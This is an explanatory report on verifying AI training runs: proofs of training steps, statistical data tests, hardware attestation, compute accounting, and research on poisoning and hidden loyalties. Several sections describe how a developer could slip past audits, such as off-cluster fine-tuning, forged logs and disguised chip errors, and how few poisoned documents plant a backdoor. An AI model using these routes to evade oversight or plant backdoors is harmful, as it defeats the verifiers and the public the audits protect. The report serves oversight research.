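Before training starts, the developer publishes a commitment to the dataset, the starting weights and a machine-readable specification of one complete training step, including the order of additions and the random seeds. The auditor then picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer proves that it ran the first step on them as specified. During the run, the chips hash six tables of numbers per layer at every step and add the results to a chain. The developer also keeps the weights from the last 100 steps, which take up about 81 terabytes for a model of this size. To answer a challenge about an older step, the developer must either have kept the weights from every step or recompute them from saved checkpoints.

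All these records come from the developer, who could invent a consistent set for a computation that never took place. The auditor therefore installs taps that hash the traffic on the cables between the machines (servers with typically eight chips each). Since the training is deterministic, the specified step must produce exactly the traffic that the taps recorded. A weaker version relies on network cards that sign what they send, which requires trusting the cards' maker.

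The auditor reveals its random seed only after the record is sealed. The seed selects a step, an operation within it and some entries of the result. If it selects one entry of a matrix product, the developer reruns the step and passes the relevant row of inputs, the column of weights and the result to a public checking program. This program runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that turns the execution of any program into a proof. It checks the numbers against the committed hashes, recomputes the entry with the chip's rounding and, if the value crossed the network, compares it with the tap's record. The auditor receives only a proof that these checks passed.

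With a row length of 16,384, checking one entry of the product takes about 1.5 million constraints, so checking all 33.5 million entries would take about 5 × 10¹³. The design checks 4,605 entries, because if 1 per cent of the entries are false, the chance of missing all the false ones is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. If only one entry in 10,000 is false, that chance rises to 63 per cent. For the attention calculation, which the chips do in one piece without storing the intermediate tables, the design checks only 500 results.

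### Costs and how firm they are

The paper estimates the developer's costs for a training run of 100 million dollars:

| Item | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the arithmetic deterministic | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with 8 chips |
| Hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for an optimized program |
| Answering the auditor's challenges | about 0.33% | Estimate |
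| Storing recent weights | under 0.1% | Estimate |

Together these come to roughly 2 to 10 per cent. This total is not directly comparable with the factor of 5 × 10⁵, which is for proving the entire run. The challenge budget covers only 10,000 checks of single operations, 600 of one or several layers, and ten of complete steps. Proving one complete step would occupy 1,024 chips for about seven hours and cost about 14,000 dollars. At that price, proving all 100,000 steps would cost 1.4 billion dollars, 14 times the training budget, and would still check only a sample of the numbers within each step.

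The estimate for a step may also be too low because it assumes 2,048 tokens per step. Each entry of a weight's gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the step, so in a step with a million tokens, a sampled entry needs a far longer sum. For one of the attention matrices, the sampled checks would then take about 30 times as much computation, unless the protocol also sampled the partial sums from individual chips.

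The measured part applies only when the machines split the model's weights between chips in one particular way. Large runs often also split each matrix product among the chips of one machine, and making that arrangement deterministic currently cuts communication speed by 64 to 89 per cent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom software to solve this and think the effect on total training time would be small, but they haven't confirmed it. The slowdowns in ReplayAudit and Open-1B were also well above 8 per cent, although their set-ups differed.

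Nobody has built the central part of the design or demonstrated the design at frontier scale. The paper lists 13 open problems and names the proof of the backward pass as the riskiest. Kaizen proved a backward pass for a model with ten million weights, although the paper says in one place that nobody has done so for a model with a million. Kaizen's model was an image network, and its proof used whole-number arithmetic. The open problem is to prove the backward pass of a language model in the chips' own floating-point arithmetic, and the paper acknowledges that a fundamental obstacle there would mean redesigning the protocol. It estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months with coordinated progress on these problems, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips.

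### What could still get past the challenges

The design works best against a developer who hides a lot of computing. If the developer trained on twice as much data as it declared, half the inputs would be missing from the committed dataset, and seven random checks would expose this 99 per cent of the time. Value tampering may need only one undeclared example for every 10,000 declared ones, and the auditor would then need about 46,000 checks to be equally sure of exposing it.

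Like any random audit, this one is also likely to miss a single false step, because checking 1,000 of 100,000 steps gives about a 1 per cent chance of catching it. The taps' one improvement on a plain replay audit is that they count the exchanges between machines, so a developer who added a thousand steps to the run on the monitored cluster would produce extra traffic. But the developer could do the same fine-tuning on a single machine, where the taps record nothing, or in another building, and load the altered weights afterwards. Only a challenge to the step where the weights were loaded would then reveal the change.

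Chips also make silent errors. A run of this size would have about 100 to 1,000 of them, by the paper's estimate, and an attacker could pass off a deliberate change as one of these errors. Telling the two apart is an open problem.

The confidentiality that makes the scheme attractive to developers also limits what an auditor can learn about a model's values. The auditor sees only a hash of the specification. A passed challenge therefore establishes that the run followed some specification fixed beforehand, but the auditor can't check that specification for an objective that favours somebody. The developer can make public promises in advance, for example about total computing, the absence of a training phase, or the share of the data that a public classifier flags. The proofs then enforce these promises, which cover only what someone thought to ask for.

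The base protocol leaves out several parts of training that matter at the frontier. It doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, in which the model's own computations determine which parts of the network process each token. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or traffic between chips inside one machine.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues sketch how reinforcement learning could be added. The developer would commit to the random seeds, so that the model's answers during training can be reproduced, and to the rule or model that scores them. If a trained model does the scoring, its own training needs a proof as well. They recommend starting with mathematics and code, where a fixed program can check answers, and adding trained judges later. A judge with a slight bias toward answers that flatter one politician is much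 harder to spot than a program that marks wrong sums as correct.

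## Statistical tests of declared data against the finished weights

Replay and zero-knowledge proofs check the steps of a training run, while statistical tests look for traces that the training data left in the weights. These tests need much less computing than a rerun, and they work even if the verifier's chips round numbers differently from the developer's.

Choi and colleagues based their checks on a trace that training data leave in a model. A model that has just trained on a batch predicts that batch better than similar text it has never processed, and this advantage shrinks as training continues. The losses of successive checkpoints therefore show roughly when the model trained on which data. A developer who invents checkpoints, or lists data it never used, would have to fake this pattern too.

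### Memorization scores

The developer gives the verifier its data, its training code and a series of checkpoints, and keeps a small part of the dataset, the validation set, out of training. For a training example d and weights W, the memorization score is

M(d, W) = (average loss of W on the validation set) − (loss of W on d)

A positive score means that the model predicts d better than a typical held-out example. Some texts are easy to predict anyway, so the verifier also computes how much the score rose between one checkpoint and the next:

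Δ(d, i) = M(d, W_i) − M(d, W_{i−1})

Suppose the validation loss falls from 3.50 to 3.48 between two checkpoints, while the loss on one example falls from 3.60 to 3.45. The example's score, which is the validation loss minus the example's loss, rises by 0.13, from −0.10 to 0.03. For an example that the model did not train on in that interval, the average rise would be close to zero.

Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They scored each stretch of data against every checkpoint, and on average the score peaked at the checkpoint immediately after the stretch. They found the same pattern in three of EleutherAI's Pythia models, which have 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights and whose exact data order is public. The pattern was clearer in larger models, and a sample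 of 1 per cent of the data was usually enough to show it. It weakened near the end of training, when the learning rate is small, but remained visible in the largest model. All of these were pretraining runs, so the experiments don't show how well the scores work for post-training.

To check the declared order, the verifier finds the median rise across the whole dataset at a checkpoint. It then draws examples from the data that the developer claims to have used just before that checkpoint. If the claim is false, each example is equally likely to be above or below the median, so the probability that at least 70 of 100 are above it is about 4 in 100,000. The verifier can pool the counts from all checkpoints, so it needs few examples from each.

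The test would mean little if the developer could choose the order of the training data. Choi and colleagues therefore compute the random seed from the hashes of all the training examples, plus a 32-bit number that the developer picks so that it can run several experiments. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the data order. If the developer later edits even one example, the order changes completely and no longer fits the checkpoints. The developer also can't write a batch that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when that batch comes up. The method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the dataset has to exist before training starts. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also points out this gap.

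### What the scores detect and miss

The scores also give an estimate of how much declared data the developer skipped. Suppose 10 per cent of validation examples have a rise below some threshold, as do 1 per cent of the examples the model trained on. If the developer skipped half of a stretch, about 5.5 per cent of the listed examples will fall below the threshold (half of 1 per cent plus half of 10 per cent). Dividing this by the 10 per cent for validation examples gives 0.55, an upper limit on the skipped share. For an honest stretch, the limit would be 0.1.

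Choi and colleagues tried four ways of falsifying the GPT-2 record. They present the results as plots, not as detection rates.

| Change to the record | Extent | Memorization scores | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining two separate runs | Switch after the 9th checkpoint | Memory of earlier data stops at the join | The weights jump at the join |
| Inventing checkpoints between two real ones | From the 5th checkpoint to the last | No peak where the declared data should produce one | None, as the validation loss looks normal |
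| Adding undeclared data | 50% more web text or 5% more code in one stretch | No difference | The weights move farther than usual, and replay gives different weights |
| Skipping declared data | 5%, 50% or 95% of a stretch | The estimated limit separates all three from an honest stretch | Replay would give different weights |

The estimate for skipped data was also close in the two larger Pythia models, but too loose to be useful in the smallest.

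These tests take about 1.3 per cent of the compute used for the training run. The verifier computes losses for four samples, each 1 per cent the size of the training data, and computing a loss takes about a third of the compute needed to train on the same text. The scores serve mainly to choose which stretches of training to replay, and replaying the suspicious ones takes additional compute.

The tests can't directly detect added data, because the verifier can't score a text it doesn't know about. It has to rely on the size of the weight changes, which a developer can disguise. The developer can replace some declared examples with undeclared ones, so the amount of training looks normal, or secretly lower the learning rate to shrink the changes. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol therefore cannot yet detect inserted backdoors, even with the replays.

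Liu and Sharma compared the 2023 test with their own system of sealed records and random replays. They substituted, added and removed training sequences in varying amounts, and found that the 2023 test could not reliably detect additions. Its evidence that a model trained on the declared data can be sound even if the model also trained on undeclared data.

Small additions matter most for value tampering, because a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a behaviour. The smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tried on GPT-2 was 5 per cent of a stretch of training containing about 490 million tokens, or roughly 25 million tokens. An attacker who planted 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each would add half a million tokens, a fiftieth of that amount.

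### Testing a finished model against the order of its data

Choi and colleagues need checkpoints from the whole run. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only the training data in order and the ability to query the finished model. In the paper's example, a developer, Alice, suspects that Bob's product secretly runs on a modified copy of her model. Later training examples partly overwrite the effects of earlier ones, like new text on an erased parchment (a palimpsest), so a finished model tends to predict the later examples slightly better.

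Alice measures the likelihood Bob's model assigns to each of a large sample of her training sequences. She then computes the Spearman correlation between these likelihoods and the sequences' positions in her run. This statistic measures whether the ranks of the two lists rise together, with 0 for no relation and 1 for perfect agreement. If Alice shuffled her data at random and Bob's model is independent of her run, any correlation is due to chance, whatever data Bob used. The p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this strong by chance, is therefore exact.

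The correlations are small, between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes them convincing. The strength of the evidence depends roughly on the correlation multiplied by the square root of the number of sequences. With a correlation of 0.01 and 10,000 sequences, the product is 1, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least that large about one time in six. With a million sequences, the product is 10, and the probability drops to about 1 in 10²³. Comparing each likelihood with that from an unrelated model corrects for texts that are easy to predict, and cuts the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten.

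Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned descendants of the open Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion weights. The p-value was at most about 1 in 100 million in all but six cases. The three weakest results among the Pythia models came from small models whose fine-tuning had badly damaged their ability to predict ordinary text. The trace of the training order also survived extensive further training. One OLMo model with 7 billion weights had trained on another 544 billion tokens after its first pass through the data, and testing for the data order of that first pass still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰.

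The team also found a false claim about training data by accident. According to its documentation, the model pythia-2.8b-deduped trained on a version of its dataset without duplicates. Its likelihoods instead fitted the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). The false claim was probably unintentional, but the finding shows that such a test can contradict a developer's account of a released model.

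If Bob publishes only text and gives no access to the model that wrote it, Alice can retrain the last part of her run several times with the data in a different order, then check whether Bob's text is unusually likely under her original model compared with the retrained ones. In tests on models with only 3 million weights, repeating the last 2 per cent of training was enough to identify text of 320 tokens with a p-value below 1 in 1,000.

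These p-values assume that Alice gives the true order. A developer that wanted to pass off a model as the product of a clean dataset could measure the model's likelihoods on that dataset after training, sort the documents by likelihood, and declare the result as the training order. The correlation would then be very strong, but it would not be evidence of the real order. The verifier therefore needs the developer to have committed to the order before training, or a seed that fixes it, as in the scheme of Choi and colleagues. A developer that doesn't want to disclose everything could reveal the order of one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, and let an outsider run the test on that.

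### Testing two sets of weights for a common origin

A developer may also lie about a model's starting point, for example by claiming to have trained from scratch when it fine-tuned another developer's model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models began from separate random weights. The test needs both sets of weights but no training data.

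Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, and their order is arbitrary. Rearranging units A, B and C as C, A, B, and moving their connections with them, gives a model that behaves identically. Random starting weights favour no particular order, and ordinary training treats all the units alike. To test whether two models have a common origin, Zhu and colleagues pair each unit in one with a similar unit in the other. The pairing is random if the models have separate origins, but if they have a common origin, each unit tends to pair with the one in the same position. The test measures how close the pairing comes to that pattern and combines the results over all layers.

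Researchers ran a statistical test for common ancestry on 21 models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. The models in 69 of those pairs shared an ancestor, and the test identified all 69 with p-values too small for the software to represent. One of these models started from Meta's Llama 2 and trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself had trained on. The test also confirmed that Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2.

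A cheat could defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed another, which pairs the units twice, using two different sets of internal signals, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so it doesn't affect whether they agree. The new version has no proven p-value, but its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models looked the way p-values should. It still detected the relationship after the team replaced and retrained individual layers.

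The test can expose an undeclared ancestor, which might have passed a backdoor to the new model. It can't show which of two related models came first, or whether both descend from a third. It also provides no information about the training data. The test treats two models as independent if they were trained on the same text from different random weights, and it treats a model trained on another model's answers as independent of that model.

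### Why exclusion is harder to show than inclusion

The tests by Kuditipudi et al. and Zhu et al. still work after heavy fine-tuning, which helps identify stolen models but means the tests can miss value tampering. If a developer secretly fine-tunes its declared model before releasing it, both tests will still correctly link the released model to the declared run, because it descends from that run. Comparing the hashes of the declared and released weights would expose the extra training, as it would any swapped weights.

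A statistical test can generally support the claim that a model trained on certain data, because the verifier has those data and can measure their effect. To support the claim that the model trained on nothing else, the verifier would have to measure the effect of data it can't identify. Liu and Sharma observe that statistical methods usually provide evidence only that a model did train on given data, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists verifying that a model did not train on a given dataset as a problem for future research. Even when the verifier has a particular document in mind, a low memorization score doesn't rule out that the model trained on it, because the model may have done so early in the run and lost most of the trace.

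A developer can also dispute a positive result from a membership inference test, which estimates whether a particular example was in the training data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes how a developer can use the forging method of Thudi and colleagues to present a training log that omits the example but produces nearly the same model. Kong and colleagues produced valid logs of this kind for at least 98.8 per cent of the examples in a dataset of handwritten digits and 87.8 per cent in CIFAR-10. The experiments used small image models, and whether a log counts as valid again depends on the verifier's tolerance.

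The forgery failed for outliers, the examples least like the rest of the data, because no combination of ordinary examples imitates their effect. Planted text may well be an outlier, which would make it hard for a developer to attribute its effect to other data. But the verifier has to find the text before testing for it.

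## Hardware attestation and devices that watch the chips

A statistical test can't rule out undeclared training data unless the verifier knows which text to test for. The machine that did the training processed every batch, so it can provide better evidence. Hardware attestation is a way to get a reliable report from that machine even when the verifier doesn't trust its owner. A chip signs a statement about the software it ran and the data it processed, using a secret key that the owner can't read.

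### How attestation works

1. The maker gives each chip a key. The secret half stays inside the chip. The maker signs a certificate saying that the public half belongs to a genuine chip.
2. The chip starts up. A feature called secure boot checks the signature on the firmware and operating system and refuses to run versions that nobody has approved.
3. The chip measures the program. It loads the program into an enclave, a region of memory that the operating system and the machine's owner can't read or change, and hashes what it has loaded.
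4. The program does its work and requests a report. The report contains the program's hash, version numbers for the chip's own software, and a short field that the program fills in itself, for instance with a hash of its output. The chip signs the report.
5. The verifier checks the signatures. With the maker's public root key it checks the chip's certificate, and with the certificate it checks the report. It then compares the program's hash with that of code it has already read and approved.

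Much of the assurance depends on the last comparison, because a genuine chip will also sign a report about a program written to deceive. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), a system that issues signed statements about models, gives its verifier a list of approved program hashes and the kind of claim each program may make. Duddu and colleagues point out that attestation establishes which computation ran, not whether it was right. If a program is supposed to train with a privacy safeguard but the safeguard has a bug, the chip will still sign the report.

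### Certificates for training jobs

In Duddu and colleagues' design, a program inside an enclave trains the model, and the signed report includes hashes of the dataset, the model's architecture and the finished weights. If each report also includes the hash of the input weights, the reports form a chain. The table shows an invented example with hashes shortened to two characters.

| Job | Input weights | Data | Code | Output weights |
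|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | a1 (random, from a public seed) | d1 | c1 | b7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | b7 | d2 | c2 | e4 |
| Reinforcement learning | e4 | d3 (prompts) | c3 | f9 |

A customer who receives the model hashes the file and gets f9. The verifier finds the certificate with f9 as its output and e4 as its starting point, then follows the chain back to the random weights. Weights swapped after training would match no certificate. An engineer could do extra fine-tuning in an approved enclave, but the chain would then include a separate hash of the data used. Discarded branches don't affect the check, because the verifier starts from the released model and follows only the jobs that led to it.

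A complete chain therefore also supports the claim that the model trained on nothing else, which statistical tests can't establish. That claim depends on the enclave reading only the data it hashes. Duddu and colleagues run their programs with Gramine, software that lets an enclave open only the files on a fixed list. Gramine checks the "trusted" files on the list against their hashes but doesn't check the "allowed" files, so a developer could feed in undeclared data through an "allowed" file. The program's hash covers the list, so a verifier who reads the list can see which files are "allowed".

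*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a chain of this kind built at Intel. Each signed record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so the chain covers data preparation and evaluation as well as training. An append-only public log stores the records, so a developer can't withdraw one later. Atlas assumes that whoever runs the log is honest.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a training record that contains the versions of the data and code, the software packages, the optimizer and learning-rate schedule, the random seeds, the type of chip and its driver, and the hashes of the outputs. The organization signs the record under its own identity, which shows who made the claim and that nobody has changed it since. A chip's signature can also show that the training took place as described, but the organization's signature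 doesn't. Tan and colleagues have not yet published measurements, and they caution that integrity checks can't rule out a backdoor. A chain of certificates can't rule one out either, because it can accurately record training on poisoned data.

### What enclaves can run

In Duddu and colleagues' experiments, hashing and signing added at most 0.32 per cent to training time, and 0.01 per cent or less for all but the smallest models. But the baseline was training that already ran inside an enclave on an ordinary processor, and the largest model had 14.7 million weights. One text classifier with 2 million weights took about 59 hours to train on 37,500 film reviews. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the enclave itself slows training. Training an image model on 2,048 examples took 6.8 seconds on ordinary accelerators and 211 seconds entirely inside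 an enclave, about 31 times as long.

Atlas added less than 8 per cent to training time in preliminary tests, which involved fine-tuning the older language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. These are small jobs, and the prototype attests the processor but not the graphics chips, which Spoczynski and colleagues say are currently difficult to attest.

Since 2023, NVIDIA has sold graphics chips with a feature called Confidential Computing, which extends the enclave to the graphics chip. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that the user has to trust only the processor and the graphics chip, including the memory inside its package. The cables and connections between them are untrusted, so the chips encrypt everything they send and attach a tag that reveals any alteration.

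That makes training on several chips slow, because the chips have to add up their gradients at every step. They usually pass pieces of the gradient around a ring. With n chips, a full exchange takes 2(n − 1) rounds, and in each round every chip has to encrypt and tag one piece and decrypt and check another. That makes two security operations per chip in each round and 4(n − 1) over the whole exchange, or 12 with four chips. The language model GPT-2 XL splits its gradient into 142 exchanges per step, so each step needs

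4 × 142 × (4 − 1) = 1,704

operations. Ordinarily, the chips hide the cost of these exchanges by computing at the same time. With encryption switched on, a step took 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL and 8.7 times as long on average over six models. Sending the gradient in larger bundles reduced the slowdown for GPT-2 XL to 3.03 times on four chips and 1.62 times on two.

These figures are estimates of how much NVIDIA's feature would slow training. NVIDIA had not released the driver for protected training on several chips, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on ordinary chips. When they compared the two on a single chip, their version came within 16 per cent of the real feature for image models and much closer for language models. The GPT-2 XL test also used one training example per chip, so each chip did little computing relative to its communication. When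 the team instead split the model's weights between two chips, as developers do with models too large for one, the slowdown was only 21 per cent. The study dates from 2025, and chips with built-in encryption for their connections should do better. Beyond about eight chips, though, the data usually also has to pass through the processors of different machines, which would be a further bottleneck. Frontier runs use thousands of chips, far more than Lee and colleagues tested.

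### Training on ordinary chips and checking in an enclave

Jin and colleagues avoid this problem with AFTUNE, a system that trains on ordinary chips and uses the enclave only afterwards, to rerun samples of the computation. They designed it for a customer who pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model whose weights the customer is not allowed to see. The enclave runs on the company's premises, reads the weights, and sends the customer only the result of the check, pass or fail.

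An enclave can't hold a large model and its training state, so AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, both by layer and by training step. One block might cover four of the model's layers for eight steps. During training, the company hashes and stores everything that crosses the block's borders: the signals that enter and leave those layers, the gradients that come back, and the weights and optimizer state at the start and end. An enclave can use these records to recompute the block without the rest of the model. The output of one block is the input of the next, so a false value has to appear in both, and the checks on separate blocks support each other.

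Training took 11 to 28 per cent longer for a model with 14 billion weights and 18 to 36 per cent longer for one with 8 billion. Larger blocks slowed training less but took longer to check, up to about two minutes each. Storage is a bigger problem than the slowdown. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight model on 2,048 examples left at least 131 gigabytes of records, and at that rate a million examples would leave about 64 terabytes.

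The calculated detection rates below are for the 8-billion-weight model with 2,048 examples and blocks of four layers by eight steps.

| Tampering | Blocks the customer checks | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping half the steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Skipping a quarter of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Replacing a tenth of the examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Replacing a tenth of the examples | 10%, only blocks that read the data | 97.8% |
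| Changing a fifth of the weights at one step | 30%, at random | 51.4% |
| Changing a tenth of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

In the last row, a tenth of this model's 32 layers is about three, which fit into a single block, so a customer who checks half the blocks has an even chance of checking that one. The 97.8 per cent for replaced data is less impressive than it looks, because only about one block in eight reads the training data, and checking a tenth of all the blocks covers most of those.

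AFTUNE also has to tolerate rounding differences between the graphics chips and the enclave. Jin and colleagues tried to hide a backdoor within that tolerance by altering the weights slightly, but the smallest alterations that worked were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors. But when they altered the signals between layers while the finished model was answering a question, the changes often fell within the tolerance for 16-bit arithmetic, so they recommend at least 32-bit arithmetic for checking answers.

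AFTUNE assumes that the customer supplies and hashes the training data and trusts the hash of the model to be fine-tuned. When a verifier suspects the developer, who supplies both the data and the model, AFTUNE could still show that the fine-tuning used the committed data, but not that the data or the starting model was clean.

### What the verifier has to trust

Anyone who relies on a signed report trusts the chip's maker. The maker could certify a key that isn't inside a chip, or build in a hidden way to extract keys, and a government might order it to do either. This is a serious obstacle to verification between rival countries, since one of them usually makes the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, lists as an open problem how to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches its published design.

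The verifier must also trust the firmware, because a flaw there can let an attacker change a program after the chip has hashed it. The version numbers in the report let a verifier reject firmware with known flaws, but they don't help against undiscovered or undisclosed ones. A leaked signing key is worse, because its holder can sign a false report about any training run. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge this danger and leave chip makers to address it.

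People with physical access to machines have broken enclaves. Spoczynski and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their analysis, and NVIDIA's design protects the cables between chips but depends on nobody tampering with the inside of the package. These assumptions are reasonable for a customer who rents computers from a large cloud company and mainly fears a dishonest employee or a hacker, but much less reasonable when the potential attacker is the developer's leadership, which owns the building, can keep a chip in a laboratory for months, and needs to extract only one usable key.

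Baker and colleagues therefore ask for chips that are at least tamper-evident, so that nobody can open one or switch off its secure boot without leaving signs, and for random inspections to look for those signs. Fully tamper-proof chips would need fewer inspections. Alternatively, the replay chips can be kept in a small cluster that both sides have checked and physically secured, which makes the developer's own chips less important.

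### Declared and undeclared computing

A verifier can learn nothing about a training run in another building from one model's certificate chain, even if that chain is complete and correct. The developer might deploy the model from the other run instead of the certified one, keep it for internal use, or have it write training conversations for the certified model. In the last case, the chain includes a hash of the conversations but no record of the model that wrote them.

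Attesting the model's answers closes part of this gap. Duddu and colleagues have the enclave sign a hash of each question, the model and the answer, so that a customer can tell which weights produced a reply. Each signature from the chip took about 30 milliseconds, while attesting a software key once and then signing with it took about 5 milliseconds or less. If the enclave hashes everything the model reads, a secret system prompt would change the question's hash, and a customer who knew only their own message would notice the mismatch. This works only for customers who receive the signatures, so it doesn't cover a model that the developer uses privately.

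Baker and colleagues built their framework around this problem. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts, and adapted a scheme that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear inspections. A state or company first declares its large computing sites and what it does with them. The verifier then has four tasks:

- confirm that the declared training and use of models took place as described
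- test whether the declared models, data and code comply with the rules
- confirm that the declared sites did no other large-scale work
- confirm that there are no hidden sites

Replay, proofs and certificates help with the first task. The second covers hidden values, and Baker and colleagues leave open which tests would be adequate. The other two concern undeclared computing. A violator will choose whichever task the verifier does worst, so the system is roughly as good as its weakest part. If a verifier would detect 99 per cent of false declarations but only 30 per cent of hidden sites, a violator will use a hidden site and face about a 30 per cent chance of detection.

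The paper describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle carry out all four tasks on its own.

| Layer | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chips keep signed logs of their own work | Untrusted makers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange, for comparison with the declared work | Technical and logistical problems, and the strongest versions need new hardware |
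| Power meters and other sensors | Measurements show how much work the chips did | Unsolved technical problems, and the analysis needs separate trusted chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for contradictions | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect information themselves | Adversarial, and hard for others to confirm |

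The training certificates described above each cover a job that the developer chose to run in an enclave. The signed logs in the first layer could cover every job on the chip, including jobs the developer would rather not disclose, because secure boot could let the verifier require system software that logs them all.

### Network taps and power meters

A network tap sits on the connection between chips and copies the data they send, as in the zero-knowledge design that compares hashed traffic with the declared step. Large training runs have to use the network because the chips must share their gradients. The verifier replays part of the declared run in the jointly secured cluster and checks that the traffic matches. Beforehand, the verifier makes sure that the tap records everything, and the developer makes sure that it doesn't leak the model. Baker and colleagues say that some taps could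 fit existing chips, but nobody has yet shown how to use the traffic to confirm that a cluster did only the declared work.

Power meters support what the paper calls compute accounting, which resembles checking a company's books against its bank balance. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and the developer declares one 90-day training run. The chips could supply at most 21.6 million chip-hours in that time. The power readings suggest they were busy 95 per cent of the time, or about 20.5 million chip-hours. After replaying samples, the verifier estimates that the declared run should have taken 18 million, which leaves about 2.5 million unexplained.

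The explanation may be innocent, because real training programs waste time in ways that are hard to predict. But a dishonest developer could also make its declared program slow on purpose and use the spare time for something else. Baker and colleagues therefore list calculating a given program's best possible speed and expected power draw on a given cluster as an open problem. They also want better tests to detect code and data written to pass a partial replay.

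Even good accounting would miss most value tampering. The estimate in the example would need to be accurate to within about 1 per cent to reveal a second fine-tuning run the size of Apertus's, and training on a few hundred planted conversations takes far less computing than such a run. Baker and colleagues limit their scope to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. They say this would cover a rule about 90 per cent of a frontier model's training data, but might not cover a rule about all of the data, because a developer could break that rule with little computing. They think chip logs and taps might be able to track small-scale use of a frontier model, because these record the work itself, but power meters probably could not.

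Finding hidden sites requires other methods. Inspectors could keep a register of chips and check that none have moved to an undeclared data centre, and satellite images could supplement the search. A site with thousands of chips is hard to conceal because it is a large industrial facility. The hardware needed to fine-tune an existing model can fit in one room, so for value tampering, checking whether the model in use has a complete certificate chain is more realistic than searching for every computer that could have altered it.

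### How long the hardware will take

Baker and colleagues conclude that attackers will probably be able to get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress on the problems listed in the paper. Some versions of Confidential Computing are already in use. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has tried it with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined for confidential safety tests. Baker and colleagues still give reasons to expect that attackers can break the current versions, and they call for funding, pilot projects and deliberate attempts to defeat each design.

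It doesn't translate this into a number of years in its main findings. The estimate of six to ten years for purpose-built verification chips comes from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who have a stake in it because they propose a rival method. Still, the remaining hardware work makes a long wait plausible. Engineers first have to produce open designs that both sides can examine, leading chip makers then have to adopt them, and data centres may have to replace the insecure chips they already own. Taps and sensors could arrive sooner because they attach to existing machines.

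Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology and could start almost at once. They work best against projects that involve many people. Baker and colleagues doubt that these methods would reliably expose small-scale use of a frontier model, which needs only a few participants. The same doubt applies to an executive who plants a secret loyalty in a model with the help of one or two engineers.

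## Experiments with poisoned data and hidden loyalties

An executive who plants a loyalty through the declared training data, with help from one or two engineers, can still give the verifier a truthful record. How serious this is depends on how much planted data it takes to instill the loyalty, and on whether someone who reads the data or questions the model would notice. Researchers have begun to measure both, on models much smaller than frontier models.

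### How much poison a simple backdoor needs

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. This made poisoning look impractical for large models, which normally train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. For the largest model in their study, 0.1 per cent would be about 155,000 documents.

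The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, pretrained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, normally on about 20 tokens per weight. That meant 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into the data and, for the two smaller models, also varied the amount of clean text. It trained each configuration with three random seeds, which made 72 models.

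The planted behaviour was a crude one, in which the model wrote gibberish when a trigger string appeared in the prompt and wrote normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. They compared the perplexity of the generated text (roughly, how improbable it is) with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's standard dataset and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's.

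An outsider could plausibly supply that much. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset.

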